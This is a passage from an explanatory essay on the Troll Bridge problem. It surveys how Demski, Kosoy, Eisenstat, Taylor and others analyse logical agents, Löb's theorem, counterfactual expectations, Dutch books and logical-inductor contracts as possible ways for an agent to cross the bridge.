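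This version passes the first test but fails the second, because no learner could cross safely. In *Troll Bridge*, Demski compares the learner to someone who gets burned every time they put a hand in the fire. There is nothing wrong with keeping the hand out. The original problem is disturbing because the agent could cross safely but is certain that it couldn't.

The tests reflect a difference that matters for the broad claim, even though one could object that they are made to exclude learners. A designer can prevent the learner's refusal by choosing a different starting value, but doing so can't change what PA proves.

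The tests also exclude some agents that use logic. With the cap on trades in *Passing Troll Bridge*, whether the agent crosses depends on which traders start out rich. A refusal to cross would therefore fail the first test, even though the agent reads theorems every day.

### The exchange with Vanessa Kosoy

Other learners handle uncertainty in a more sophisticated way but still don't have to respect logic. Vanessa Kosoy works on one such approach, infra-Bayesianism. In AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), a podcast interview, Kosoy explains that the agent holds a set of probability distributions instead of one. It chooses the action whose worst expected value across the set is highest, as if an adversary picked the distribution.

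On the bridge, such an agent might put the chance of an explosion between 0 and 10%. The worst-case expected value of crossing is then 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8, so the agent crosses. If the range went up to 60%, the worst case would be −2 and the agent would stay. The agent is cautious, but its decision depends on its beliefs about the risk, as one would want.

Demski wrote that infra-Bayesianism doesn't respect logic in the way that Troll Bridge requires, and that it wasn't clear how to change this. Kosoy then asked whether there was a toy problem in which an infra-Bayesian agent would fail for this reason.

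Demski had none to offer and didn't claim that one exists. Demski's point was that it's hard to construct an interesting Troll Bridge for an agent that doesn't respect logic. The obvious translation, a troll that punishes exploration, isn't close enough to the original. Demski also denied having argued that agents must respect logic, and didn't want to call an agent defective for failing to do so.

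This reply limits the broad claim a good deal, but Demski still thought that we learn less from a decision theory that doesn't represent the agent as reasoning logically. A highly capable reinforcement learner should use logical reasoning internally, even if its learning algorithm doesn't explicitly involve logic. One could then ask how it gets past the troll. Demski found it quite plausible that such learners would handle the bridge well, because they would eventually discard any internal model that failed. However, their success in crossing wouldn't show us what the correct reasoning is.

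Whether learning would discard the failing models again depends on what the troll counts as a bad reason for crossing, and on which model the learner trusted first. Suppose a learner contains two models, a logical one that recommends staying and a simpler one that recommends crossing. To find out which is better, the learner has to follow the simpler one for a while. If the troll looks only at that model's reasons, the crossings succeed and the learner drops the logical model. If the troll treats these trials as exploration, the crossings end in explosions and the learner keeps the logical model.

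Kosoy's own work also gives reason to doubt that a capable learner must come to believe something like PA. Kosoy has proposed a reinforcement learner that can run any program on a computer for a limited time. The learner initially expects computations to give consistent answers, and it learns when running a program is worth the effort. Kosoy doubts that a practical version could start with anything nearly as strong as the ability to prove theorems about programs in PA. Such an agent could learn a lot about mathematics by calculating, without the kind of self-reference that Löb's theorem requires.

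This doesn't rule out learning PA later. Kosoy suggested studying Troll Bridge with an infra-Bayesian version of modal logic, but didn't know what would result.

### An agent that sometimes slips

A reader of a later introduction to Troll Bridge asked whether fallibility solves the problem, since a real agent might do what a proof implies only 99.9% of the time. The author agreed that this could block the Löbian proof, but found it unsatisfying to adjust an agent's policy just for this purpose. The reader replied that no adjustment is necessary, because even an agent with a strict policy shouldn't be certain of following it when something random could always go wrong.

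Agents do sometimes act by accident, so it is fair to consider such cases, but how much they help depends on what the troll punishes. Suppose the agent crosses by accident 0.1% of the time. If the troll punishes only inconsistency, an accidental crossing is safe, so a proof that crossing yields −10 no longer makes that true, and the argument fails. The troll might also punish accidents, since an accident seems at least as bad a reason for crossing as exploration. In that case, an agent with such a proof gets −10 whenever it crosses, and the argument works as it did for the agent that explores.

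The agent might instead be fallible in its beliefs. Let B once more be the statement that if the agent crosses, it gets −10, and suppose the agent gives B a probability of 99.9% after proving it. B is false only if the agent crosses and gets something else, so the agent gives a safe crossing a probability of 0.1%. The conditional expectation of crossing then depends on how likely the agent thinks it is to cross:

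| Probability of crossing | Chance of success, given crossing | Value of crossing |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.2% | −9.96 |
| 1% | 10% | −8 |
| 0.2% | 50% | 0 |

The agent prefers to cross only if it gives crossing a probability below 0.2%. It would then cross because it was almost sure that it wouldn't, which resembles the chicken rule. If it noticed that it was about to cross, it would raise that probability and no longer prefer to cross.

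These figures are a partial answer to the complaint that logic is brittle. An agent that is nearly certain of B behaves much like one that is completely certain, unless it was already almost sure of staying. But the figures apply only to an agent that has a proof of B. To get that proof through Löb's theorem, PA has to rule out the case in the last row and below, and even a little doubt may prevent this.

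Doubting theorems also causes a problem, because traders can make a risk-free profit from a market that underprices a proved sentence. Demski considers loose reasoning unprincipled because nobody has given a good reason to accept this problem when reasoning about the bridge but nowhere else.

Löb's theorem stops an agent with probabilities from crossing the bridge, even though, as Demski and colleagues note, it doesn't stop such an agent from trusting its later self. The theorem doesn't apply to the trust problem because high probability takes the place of proof there. On the bridge, "provable" still means that PA has a proof, so the theorem holds. The agent's probabilities come in only when it adopts what PA has proved.

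### Cause and effect

The reader who asked about fallibility also had a more basic complaint, that the trouble seemed to come from treating cause and effect in the world as logical implication. The reader called this "just silly". Another reader agreed that it was one of the problems, and asked how an agent could ever prove that the world is a formal system, even if it is one.

Demski largely shares the first complaint, since Demski also thinks the mistake lies in inferring an action's value from an implication. The complaint is therefore a valid criticism of the agent, but agents without a naive view of causation may also be in danger. An EDT agent doesn't need to assume that implication is causation, because its conditional expectations follow what it has proved, whatever it believes about causes.

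The complaint counts against the broad claim, because it suggests how an agent could use logic and still cross. A commenter under *Troll Bridge* proposed adding a notion of causation to the logic, so that an agent could tell which implications run from causes to effects. The agent would accept a proof about an action's payoff only if the proof never ran backwards from an effect to its cause. It could still believe every theorem of PA, including those it wouldn't use to choose an action. The proposal is only a sketch, and the hard part is saying which arithmetical facts cause which.

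### Believing a theorem and acting on it

An agent can use logic in two ways. It can use logic to form its beliefs, so that it gives probability one to whatever it has proved. It can also let a proved implication fix the value of an action, so that a proof of "if I cross, I get −10" makes crossing worth −10. The Troll Bridge argument needs the second. (This is one of the conditions that all the surviving versions share.)

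For example, consider an agent that believes every theorem of PA but values crossing at the average payoff of its past crossings. Suppose it has crossed a hundred times and got 10 each time, and that the troll accepts a good record as a good reason to cross. If PA proved that crossing today yields −10, the agent would believe it and cross anyway. A proof of B therefore wouldn't stop the agent from crossing or leave it with only bad reasons to cross, so Löb's theorem can't be used to prove B. The agent crosses and gets 10. If PA is sound, it never proves B, so the agent never has to act against a theorem.

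An agent like this clearly uses logic, so the claim about all agents that use logic is too broad. Demski puts it more accurately in the reply to the first commenter, saying that the problem applies to agents whose *expectations* respect logic. That claim still covers many agents, including EDT agents that can see the relevant proofs, whether their logic was built in or learned, provided that PA can prove enough about how they respond to proofs. It leaves out the reinforcement learner, which has no proofs, and the agent with the good record, which doesn't use them to choose.

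The commenter's argument about S still matters for agents that keep their values separate from their proofs, because these agents need a way to work out what an action would lead to. If that method is a logic strong enough to describe its own proofs, the troll can target it instead of PA. The commenter thought this was hard to avoid, since it seems reasonable that if crossing would lead to A, and A implies B, then crossing would lead to B. Demski was willing to let reasoning about actions break this rule.

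## What would let a logical agent cross the bridge, and at what cost?

The Troll Bridge proof assumes that PA proves B, the statement that crossing yields −10, and derives B from that assumption. The derivation works only if the agent responds to a proof of B by valuing crossing at −10. Most proposed repairs are attempts to break this link between a proof of B and the agent's choice.

### Believing proofs a little less

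An agent can cross if it doesn't fully believe what it has proved. In the market with capped trades, the agent can see a proof of B and still give a safe crossing a high price. The drawback is that traders can make a risk-free profit when a proved sentence sells for less than a dollar.

In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski complains that improving the agent's beliefs makes its decisions worse. Each time the designer ties the market more closely to logic, it loses less money to traders. But once the tie is close enough for the Löbian argument to work, the agent goes from earning 10 at each bridge to earning nothing. The usual principles of good belief all favour tightening the tie, and none gives a reason to stop just short of that point.

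Demski still finds the approach interesting, especially if someone can give a principled reason for the looseness. But Demski's goal was harder to meet. It was to find an agent that gives probability one to whatever it has proved and still crosses the bridge.

### Stopping in time

An agent could also avoid finding the proof. Under *Troll Bridge*, the commenter who tried to design a troll for every agent suggested that an EDT agent could stop thinking and cross. It could reason that the troll punishes only bad reasons and that its own are usually good, so it will probably be fine. To make this a rule, the commenter gave the agent an extra action, "stop thinking about this", which it considers every so often and evaluates like any other action.

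This could block the proof, because the agent might now cross after avoiding the reasoning that leads to B. The agent would consider that sensible, so the troll would have no bad reasoning to punish.

Demski objected that an ordinary EDT agent has to finish calculating its expectations before it can act, so it can't stop partway. The proposal needs an agent that can act on unfinished thoughts, such as one based on a logical inductor. Such an agent would have to stop very early, because the Löbian proof is short. But a logical inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything and take time to become reasonable. By the time the agent can judge which thoughts are dangerous, it may already have found the proof. If it wrongly decides that a useful line of thought is dangerous, it has no way to discover the mistake.

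The commenter pointed out that agents also do worse on some other decision problems if they think in too much detail, so a good decision theory needs to let agents control their own thinking anyway. Demski replied that nobody has worked out how to do this either.

### Rolling beliefs back

The commenter's second proposal lets the agent find the proof, then restore its earlier beliefs, mark that line of reasoning as forbidden, and continue with other reasoning. If the agent did this every time it got bad news, it would ignore all evidence against its plans, so the commenter wanted it to choose its own rule for rolling back. An EDT agent should see that it might do well to forget Troll Bridge proofs, but that forgetting all bad news would leave it deluded.

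Demski thinks a rolled-back state is "contaminated". If the agent restored its old beliefs exactly, it would reason the same way and find the same proof again, so something has to be different the second time. The agent might notice the difference and work out what it had found. A designer could prevent this by making the decision to roll back depend only on what the agent knew at the earlier point, but then the agent could have stopped thinking at that point, as in the first proposal.

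Even complete forgetting can fail to help. Suppose someone pays an agent $100 for pressing a certain button and fines it $100 for doing anything else, but only if the agent has worked out that this scheme exists. An agent that never thinks of the scheme is not fined. An agent that works it out and then rolls back is fined, because the scheme now applies to it but it no longer knows to press the button.

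### Expectations that proofs don't control

An easier way across is to use CDT in the broad sense. An agent that chooses by its counterfactual expectations can be certain of B and still expect 10 from crossing. The proof then fails at the inference that an agent that has proved B has no good reason to cross.

For a long time Demski didn't accept this as an answer, because nobody could say what the correct counterfactuals about logic were. Eisenstat, who had presented Troll Bridge as an argument for CDT, didn't think anyone needed to. Demski came to agree by comparing counterfactuals with probabilities. The axioms of probability only rule out incoherent combinations of beliefs, and leave open how likely rain is. A theory of counterfactuals could likewise allow agents a wide range of counterfactual beliefs and rule out only the incoherent ones.

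Demski calls the most permissive theory of this kind "Permissive CDT". Let C(X | Y) mean "if Y were the case, X would be the case". The theory's one definite axiom is that C(X | Y) and Y together imply X. So if an agent believes that crossing would yield 10, and it crosses and gets −10, its belief was false. If it doesn't cross, the axiom doesn't constrain the belief. The theory can have further axioms, as long as they still allow an agent to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

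Permissive CDT has no chicken rule and doesn't force the agent to explore. The agent explores only when it expects the information to be worth the short-term loss. An agent forced to try every action would eventually press a button that destroys the world, if it had one.

### A bet against the permissive theory

This freedom lets an agent's counterfactual expectations differ from its conditional ones. Demski argues that an agent whose expectations differ this way will accept a Dutch book, a series of bets that is certain to lose money.

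Take Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, $1 in the small box, and either $10 or nothing in the big box. Suppose the agent thinks it is 50% likely to take only the big box. Given that it does, it will certainly get $10, so the conditional expectation of one-boxing is $10. But a causal agent treats the contents of the big box as fixed, with a 50% chance that the money is there, so its counterfactual expectation of one-boxing is $5.

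A bookie now offers the agent a contract. If the agent takes one box, the contract pays whatever the box contained, minus $5. If it takes both boxes, the contract pays nothing.

1. Before the decision, the agent values the contract using its ordinary probabilities. It has a 50% chance of one-boxing, in which case the contract pays $10 − $5 = $5. So the contract is worth $2.50, and the agent happily buys it for 20 cents.
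2. When it decides, the agent uses its counterfactual expectations. If it took one box, it would expect $5 from the box, so it would expect $5 − $5 = $0 from the contract. If it took both boxes, the contract would pay nothing.
3. The bookie offers to buy the contract back for 10 cents. The contract looks worthless whatever the agent does, so it sells. It has lost 10 cents for nothing.

The bookie doesn't need to know anything that the agent doesn't know, or to predict which boxes it will take. The agent doesn't learn anything new between buying and selling either. (The bets are small so that they don't affect which boxes the agent takes.)

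The argument works only if the agent gives one-boxing some probability. An agent that was sure of taking both boxes wouldn't pay anything for the contract, so the bookie couldn't exploit its beliefs about one-boxing. Defenders of CDT can say that an agent that knows its own code should be sure of what it will do. Demski replies that real reasoners usually aren't, and that a decision theory should give them good advice too.

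One reader raised a subtler objection about an agent that always tries to take both boxes but occasionally takes one by accident. The contract has value only because of these accidents. When the agent considers selling, it is choosing what to try to do, and an accident could happen whichever it chooses. So it keeps the contract and loses nothing. Demski accepted this, but argued that CDT still recommends selling, even if this agent doesn't follow the recommendation.

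Philosophers have made a similar case against CDT. In *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) describe a single choice in which an agent that follows CDT loses money in expectation. They then extend the scenario to a Dutch book over several steps.

Demski and Kosoy have both questioned how much a Dutch book proves. In *Dutch-Booking CDT*, an earlier version of the argument from 2019, Demski noted that both CDT and EDT agents can have plans that are inconsistent over time, and was unsure how much it matters that only CDT agents may lose money in this particular way. In the discussion of the 2021 post, Kosoy asked more generally why an agent should care that it would lose money on such trades if nobody in its environment can offer them. Demski agreed that this was a weakness, but thought arguments of this kind deserved some trust because they had led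 to principles that are attractive for other reasons.

Eisenstat, who had favoured something like the permissive theory for some time, eventually accepted Demski's argument.

### Two expectations that agree in practice

Troll Bridge counts against computing an action's value from what follows logically from it, and the Dutch book counts against letting that value differ from the conditional expectation. To address both arguments, Demski proposes an agent that computes both kinds of expectation separately. They agree in real situations but can differ in situations that the agent only supposes.

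Suppose an agent's counterfactual expectations are 10 for crossing and 0 for staying, and its conditional expectations happen to be the same. A bookie has no difference to exploit. The Troll Bridge argument now goes like this:

1. Suppose PA proves B. The agent respects logic, so its conditional expectation of crossing drops to −10.
2. Its counterfactual expectation of crossing is still 10, because proofs don't control it. So the agent crosses.
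3. It crossed because crossing looked like a good idea, so the troll leaves the bridge alone and the agent gets 10.

As with the agent that relies on its record of safe crossings, the Löbian argument fails and a sound PA never proves B, so the agent's conditional expectation stays at 10. The two expectations differ only in step 1, which never happens.

The commenter who had suggested rolling back found it disturbing that, in the supposed situation, the agent has proved that crossing yields −10, knows that it will cross, and still expects something better. Demski answered that this was "precisely the sacrifice I'm making in order to solve Troll Bridge", and that any solution needs something like it, because an agent whose expectations follow every implication is misled by the proof. The commenter's own proposals also have the agent ignore an implication.

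The sacrifice seems small, since the agent never has to make it in practice. It is harder to explain where the agreement comes from. Another commenter objected that an agent built with a fixed belief that crossing yields 10 hasn't shown how to reason about counterfactuals. An agent built with a fixed belief that crossing yields −10 would stay off the bridge and never test the belief. The commenter argued that this agent would even be right, because the bridge would blow up if it crossed.

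Demski proposes that the agent learn its counterfactuals from experience. If it has crossed many similar bridges safely, it should expect to cross the next one safely, whatever it could deduce. If the learned expectation kept differing from the deduced one, the agent would also have a reason to experiment. Suppose crossing is worth 10 under one expectation and −10 under the other. Crossing once would show which is right, and this would be worthwhile for an agent that cares enough about the future and isn't afraid of irreversible disasters. Demski therefore expects the two to converge in such cases, but hasn't proved that they do.

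Demski wants a "restrictive" counterfactual decision theory, with enough axioms to guarantee this convergence. But the axioms must not force the two expectations to be equal at all times. In particular, they can't include the rule that a proof of "if I cross, I get −10" settles what the agent expects from crossing, or the Troll Bridge argument would work again.

### Why the permissive theory may never learn

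The permissive theory doesn't seem to guarantee convergence. Demski shows this by repeating the same Newcomb problem many times. The agent's counterfactual expectations are prices in a logical inductor's market, where two hypotheses compete. Let *p* be the probability that the agent takes one box.

- The physical hypothesis treats the contents of the big box as fixed. One-boxing is worth 10*p* and two-boxing is worth 1 + 10*p*.
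- The logical hypothesis takes the predictor's accuracy into account. One-boxing is worth 10 and two-boxing is worth 1.

If the market can predict the agent's action, the two hypotheses assign that action the same value. For example, if *p* is 0, both assign two-boxing a value of 1. They differ only on the action the agent doesn't take, so the outcome can't show which hypothesis is right.

Now suppose that the agent is undecided, perhaps because it thinks that one-boxing might teach it something, and that *p* is 0.5. If traders who believe the physical hypothesis have most of the money, the prices move like this:

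| | Price of one-boxing's payoff | Price of two-boxing's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Before the choice | $5 | $6 |
| After the agent takes one box | $10 | $11 |
| After the agent takes both boxes | $0 | $1 |

A trader who believes the logical hypothesis buys the payoff from taking one box at $5 and sells the payoff from taking both at $6. If the agent takes one box and gets $10, the trader gains $5 on the first bet. But the physical traders now know that the big box was full, so they conclude that taking both would have paid $11, and the trader loses $5 on the second bet. If the agent takes both boxes, the trader loses $5 on the first bet and gains $5 on the second. The trader therefore never makes any money, even though the logical hypothesis correctly predicts what the agent gets every time.

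Demski wasn't certain that the physical traders could stay in control forever. One commenter suspected that the price of the untaken option might not move, in which case the trader would keep the $5. Demski replied that the physical traders would move it, since they learn from seeing what the agent chose, but added that it would be great if the commenter was right.

Eisenstat at one point defended the agent's beliefs by arguing that the agent one-boxes only to gain information, so the predictor might be rewarding experiments and would leave the box empty if the agent one-boxed for the money. No experiment could refute this suspicion. Demski accepts that an agent with that belief can't learn, but doesn't think this justifies a learning method under which the physical hypothesis wins in ordinary cases too.

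### Contracts with refunds

As a remedy, Demski suggests refunding bets about actions the agent doesn't take. In the example, whether the agent takes one box or both, the trader gains $5 on the bet about that action and gets a refund on the other bet. The logical hypothesis therefore always makes money, so it should come to dominate.

Ordinary conditional bets already work like this, but they don't get the agent across the bridge. A bet on "the agent gets across safely, given that it crosses" normally has two parts. One pays if the agent crosses safely, and the other returns the stake if it doesn't cross. A proof of B makes the first part worthless. Traders push its price to zero, so the conditional price of a safe crossing also falls to zero, and the agent stays.

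Demski proposes a contract whose two parts traders can't buy or sell separately. After a proof of B, a trader could still bet against a safe crossing, but would profit only if the agent crossed and the bridge blew up. The trader gets a refund if the agent stays and loses the bet if it crosses safely. The proof alone therefore doesn't let traders force the price down, and the agent can keep expecting a safe crossing.

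These contracts require the agent to give up the standard formula for conditional probability. Once the agent has proved B, that formula assigns a safe crossing probability zero, whatever the contract's price. Philosophers have questioned the formula where it divides by zero but generally keep it everywhere else. Demski would drop it even when the agent has a good chance of crossing, and calls this a radical rejection.

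The agent would probably still need the chicken rule, since a contract about an action it never takes always ends in a refund. The rule doesn't bring the problem back, because the agent can now cross for two reasons. It might cross because of the chicken rule, which the troll punishes, or because the contract's price made crossing look worthwhile. The second is a good reason, and the Troll Bridge argument can't rule it out.

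Demski admitted that the indivisible contract "sounds like a huge hack". Even with the contract, the agent may refuse to cross if the wrong traders start out rich. Demski was trying to define rationality broadly enough to allow crossing, and had no proposal that would make refusing irrational.

### What exists so far

*My Current Take on Counterfactuals* doesn't finish the restrictive theory. Demski described the problem of counterfactuals as mostly settled if the mathematics worked out, but listed many open questions for others to try, including which axioms are compatible with crossing the bridge and whether the refundable contracts can work inside a logical inductor. Demski, Garrabrant and Eisenstat thought someone had once worked out a similar contract for logical inductors, but they couldn't quickly reconstruct it, and Demski suspected it would have responded to proofs in the same harmful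 way.

One open question is what kind of thing a counterfactual is. If C(X | Y) is a sentence, the market can give it a probability, and Demski hoped that this would equal the probability that X would have if Y were the case. The corresponding idea for ordinary conditional probability is known as Stalnaker's thesis. It holds that P(X | Y) is the probability of some sentence "if Y, then X". Demski recounts a well-known argument against it:

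1. Split the probability of "if Y, then X" into the case where X is true and the case where X is false.
2. If X is true, the thesis gives the sentence a probability of P(X | Y and X), which is 1.
3. If X is false, it gives the sentence a probability of P(X | Y and not X), which is 0.
4. So the total is 1 × P(X) + 0 × P(not X) = P(X).

The thesis therefore implies that P(X | Y) always equals P(X), so learning one thing could never change the probability of another. Demski conceded that the hope for counterfactuals might fail for similar reasons.

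No complete construction seems to have appeared since 2021. Readers later asked in the comments whether anyone had made a serious attempt. One of them offered a theory, not yet fully formalised, under which an agent would cross the bridge and the two expectations would stay consistent. The commenter first said that an agent following the theory would take one box in Newcomb's problem, then said that its choice would depend on how the problem was set up. The theory didn't cover how an agent learns.

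Later work on related problems doesn't provide the method for evaluating counterfactuals that Demski was looking for. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) studies agents that are part of the environment they predict. It lets a modeller specify how the agents' policies depend on one another, instead of assuming that the others stay fixed when one agent changes its behaviour. Mutual cooperation can then be an equilibrium in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma. But the modeller still has to supply the method for evaluating counterfactuals.

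Ahrenbach would give up introspection so that Löb's theorem no longer applies to the agent's beliefs. This doesn't seem to address the Troll Bridge proof, which applies Löb's theorem to what PA proves. PA's theorems don't depend on how the agent's beliefs work, so the argument would still apply to an agent that used those theorems to value crossing.

### Counterfactuals from proof length

Garrabrant's conjecture about short proofs also led to *Counterfactual Induction*, which describes a market that prices what would be true in an impossible world. Ordinary conditional probabilities are unreliable there, because once a logical inductor learns that a condition is false, it prices the condition so low that traders can distort the probabilities conditional on it with very little money.

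The first idea is to measure how much faster a false assumption A leads to a contradiction when a sentence X is added. The value of X is the length of the shortest disproof of A and X together, divided by the length of the shortest disproof of A alone. If A alone takes 1,000 characters to disprove, and A and X together take 50, the value of X is 0.05. If X doesn't help, its value is 1.

This doesn't quite work, because a sentence unrelated to A gets 1 and so does its negation. The post therefore uses the ratio, slightly modified, only as an upper limit, and adds four more conditions:

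- Sentences that are equivalent by simple logic, given A, have the same value.
- The values of a sentence and its negation add up to 1.
- A itself has the value 1.
- The value of "X or Y" is at most the value of X plus the value of Y.

The resulting values aren't always probabilities. Suppose exactly one of four events happens, and any group of one, two or three events has a value of ½. The market sells a share for each of the four groups of three. If its prices were probabilities, they would add up to 3, because each event belongs to three of the groups. But the shares are worth only 4 × ½ = 2, so a trader who sold one of each would gain 1. The market therefore has to use a looser kind of price. The post's author was fairly sure that values meeting all five conditions always exist when A isn't contradictory by simple logic alone, but could show this only for the first four.

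The post doesn't test the method on Troll Bridge, and there is reason to doubt it would work there. According to *Troll Bridge*, Eisenstat designed the original example to defeat counterfactuals based on proof length, an approach Demski regards as a generalisation of the chicken rule. Anyone proposing a new version would have to show that it escapes the same argument.

### Conditional oracles

Jessica Taylor's *EDT solves 5 and 10 with conditional oracles* uses no proofs. An EDT agent that is certain it will take the five-dollar bill can't calculate the expected value of taking the ten, because it would have to divide by the probability of taking the ten, which is zero. It might then value the ten at zero and take the five, as it predicted. Taylor noticed that this failure is extremely unstable, because if the agent gives even a tiny probability to taking the ten, the division works and the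 agent sees that the ten is better.

Taylor's agent gets its conditional probabilities from an oracle, a black box that answers questions such as whether one event, given another, has a probability above one half. The oracle's answers can be random, and they must be accurate about a world that contains the oracle itself. Taylor also requires the oracle to be a limit of slightly inaccurate oracles that give every possible set of answers some probability. With any of these inaccurate oracles, the agent sometimes takes each bill, so its estimates are well defined and favour the ten. The estimates are still well defined and favour the ten in the limit, and Taylor proves that the agent then always takes the ten. The agent needs no chicken rule or random exploration.

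The method has trouble with more than two options. Taylor splits a choice among three into two steps. For example, the first step might be a choice between getting 0 and continuing, and the second a choice between ½ and 1. The agent can settle on ½ because, at the second step, it may believe that choosing 1 would have made it choose 0 at the first. It never actually does this, but the slightly inaccurate oracles can still let the possibility affect its decision. Taylor calls this a serious problem for decisions made in stages, and suggests fixing it with oracles that can choose among more than two answers.

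Taylor doesn't apply the method to Troll Bridge either. The agent doesn't act on PA's theorems, so the original argument doesn't obviously apply to it. The probabilistic troll is hard even to describe in this setting, because it has to check whether the probability of crossing is exactly zero. Taylor points out that such questions lead to a version of the liar paradox, since an agent could take an action if and only if its probability of taking it is zero. To apply the method, someone would first have to define a troll whose question the oracle can answer.
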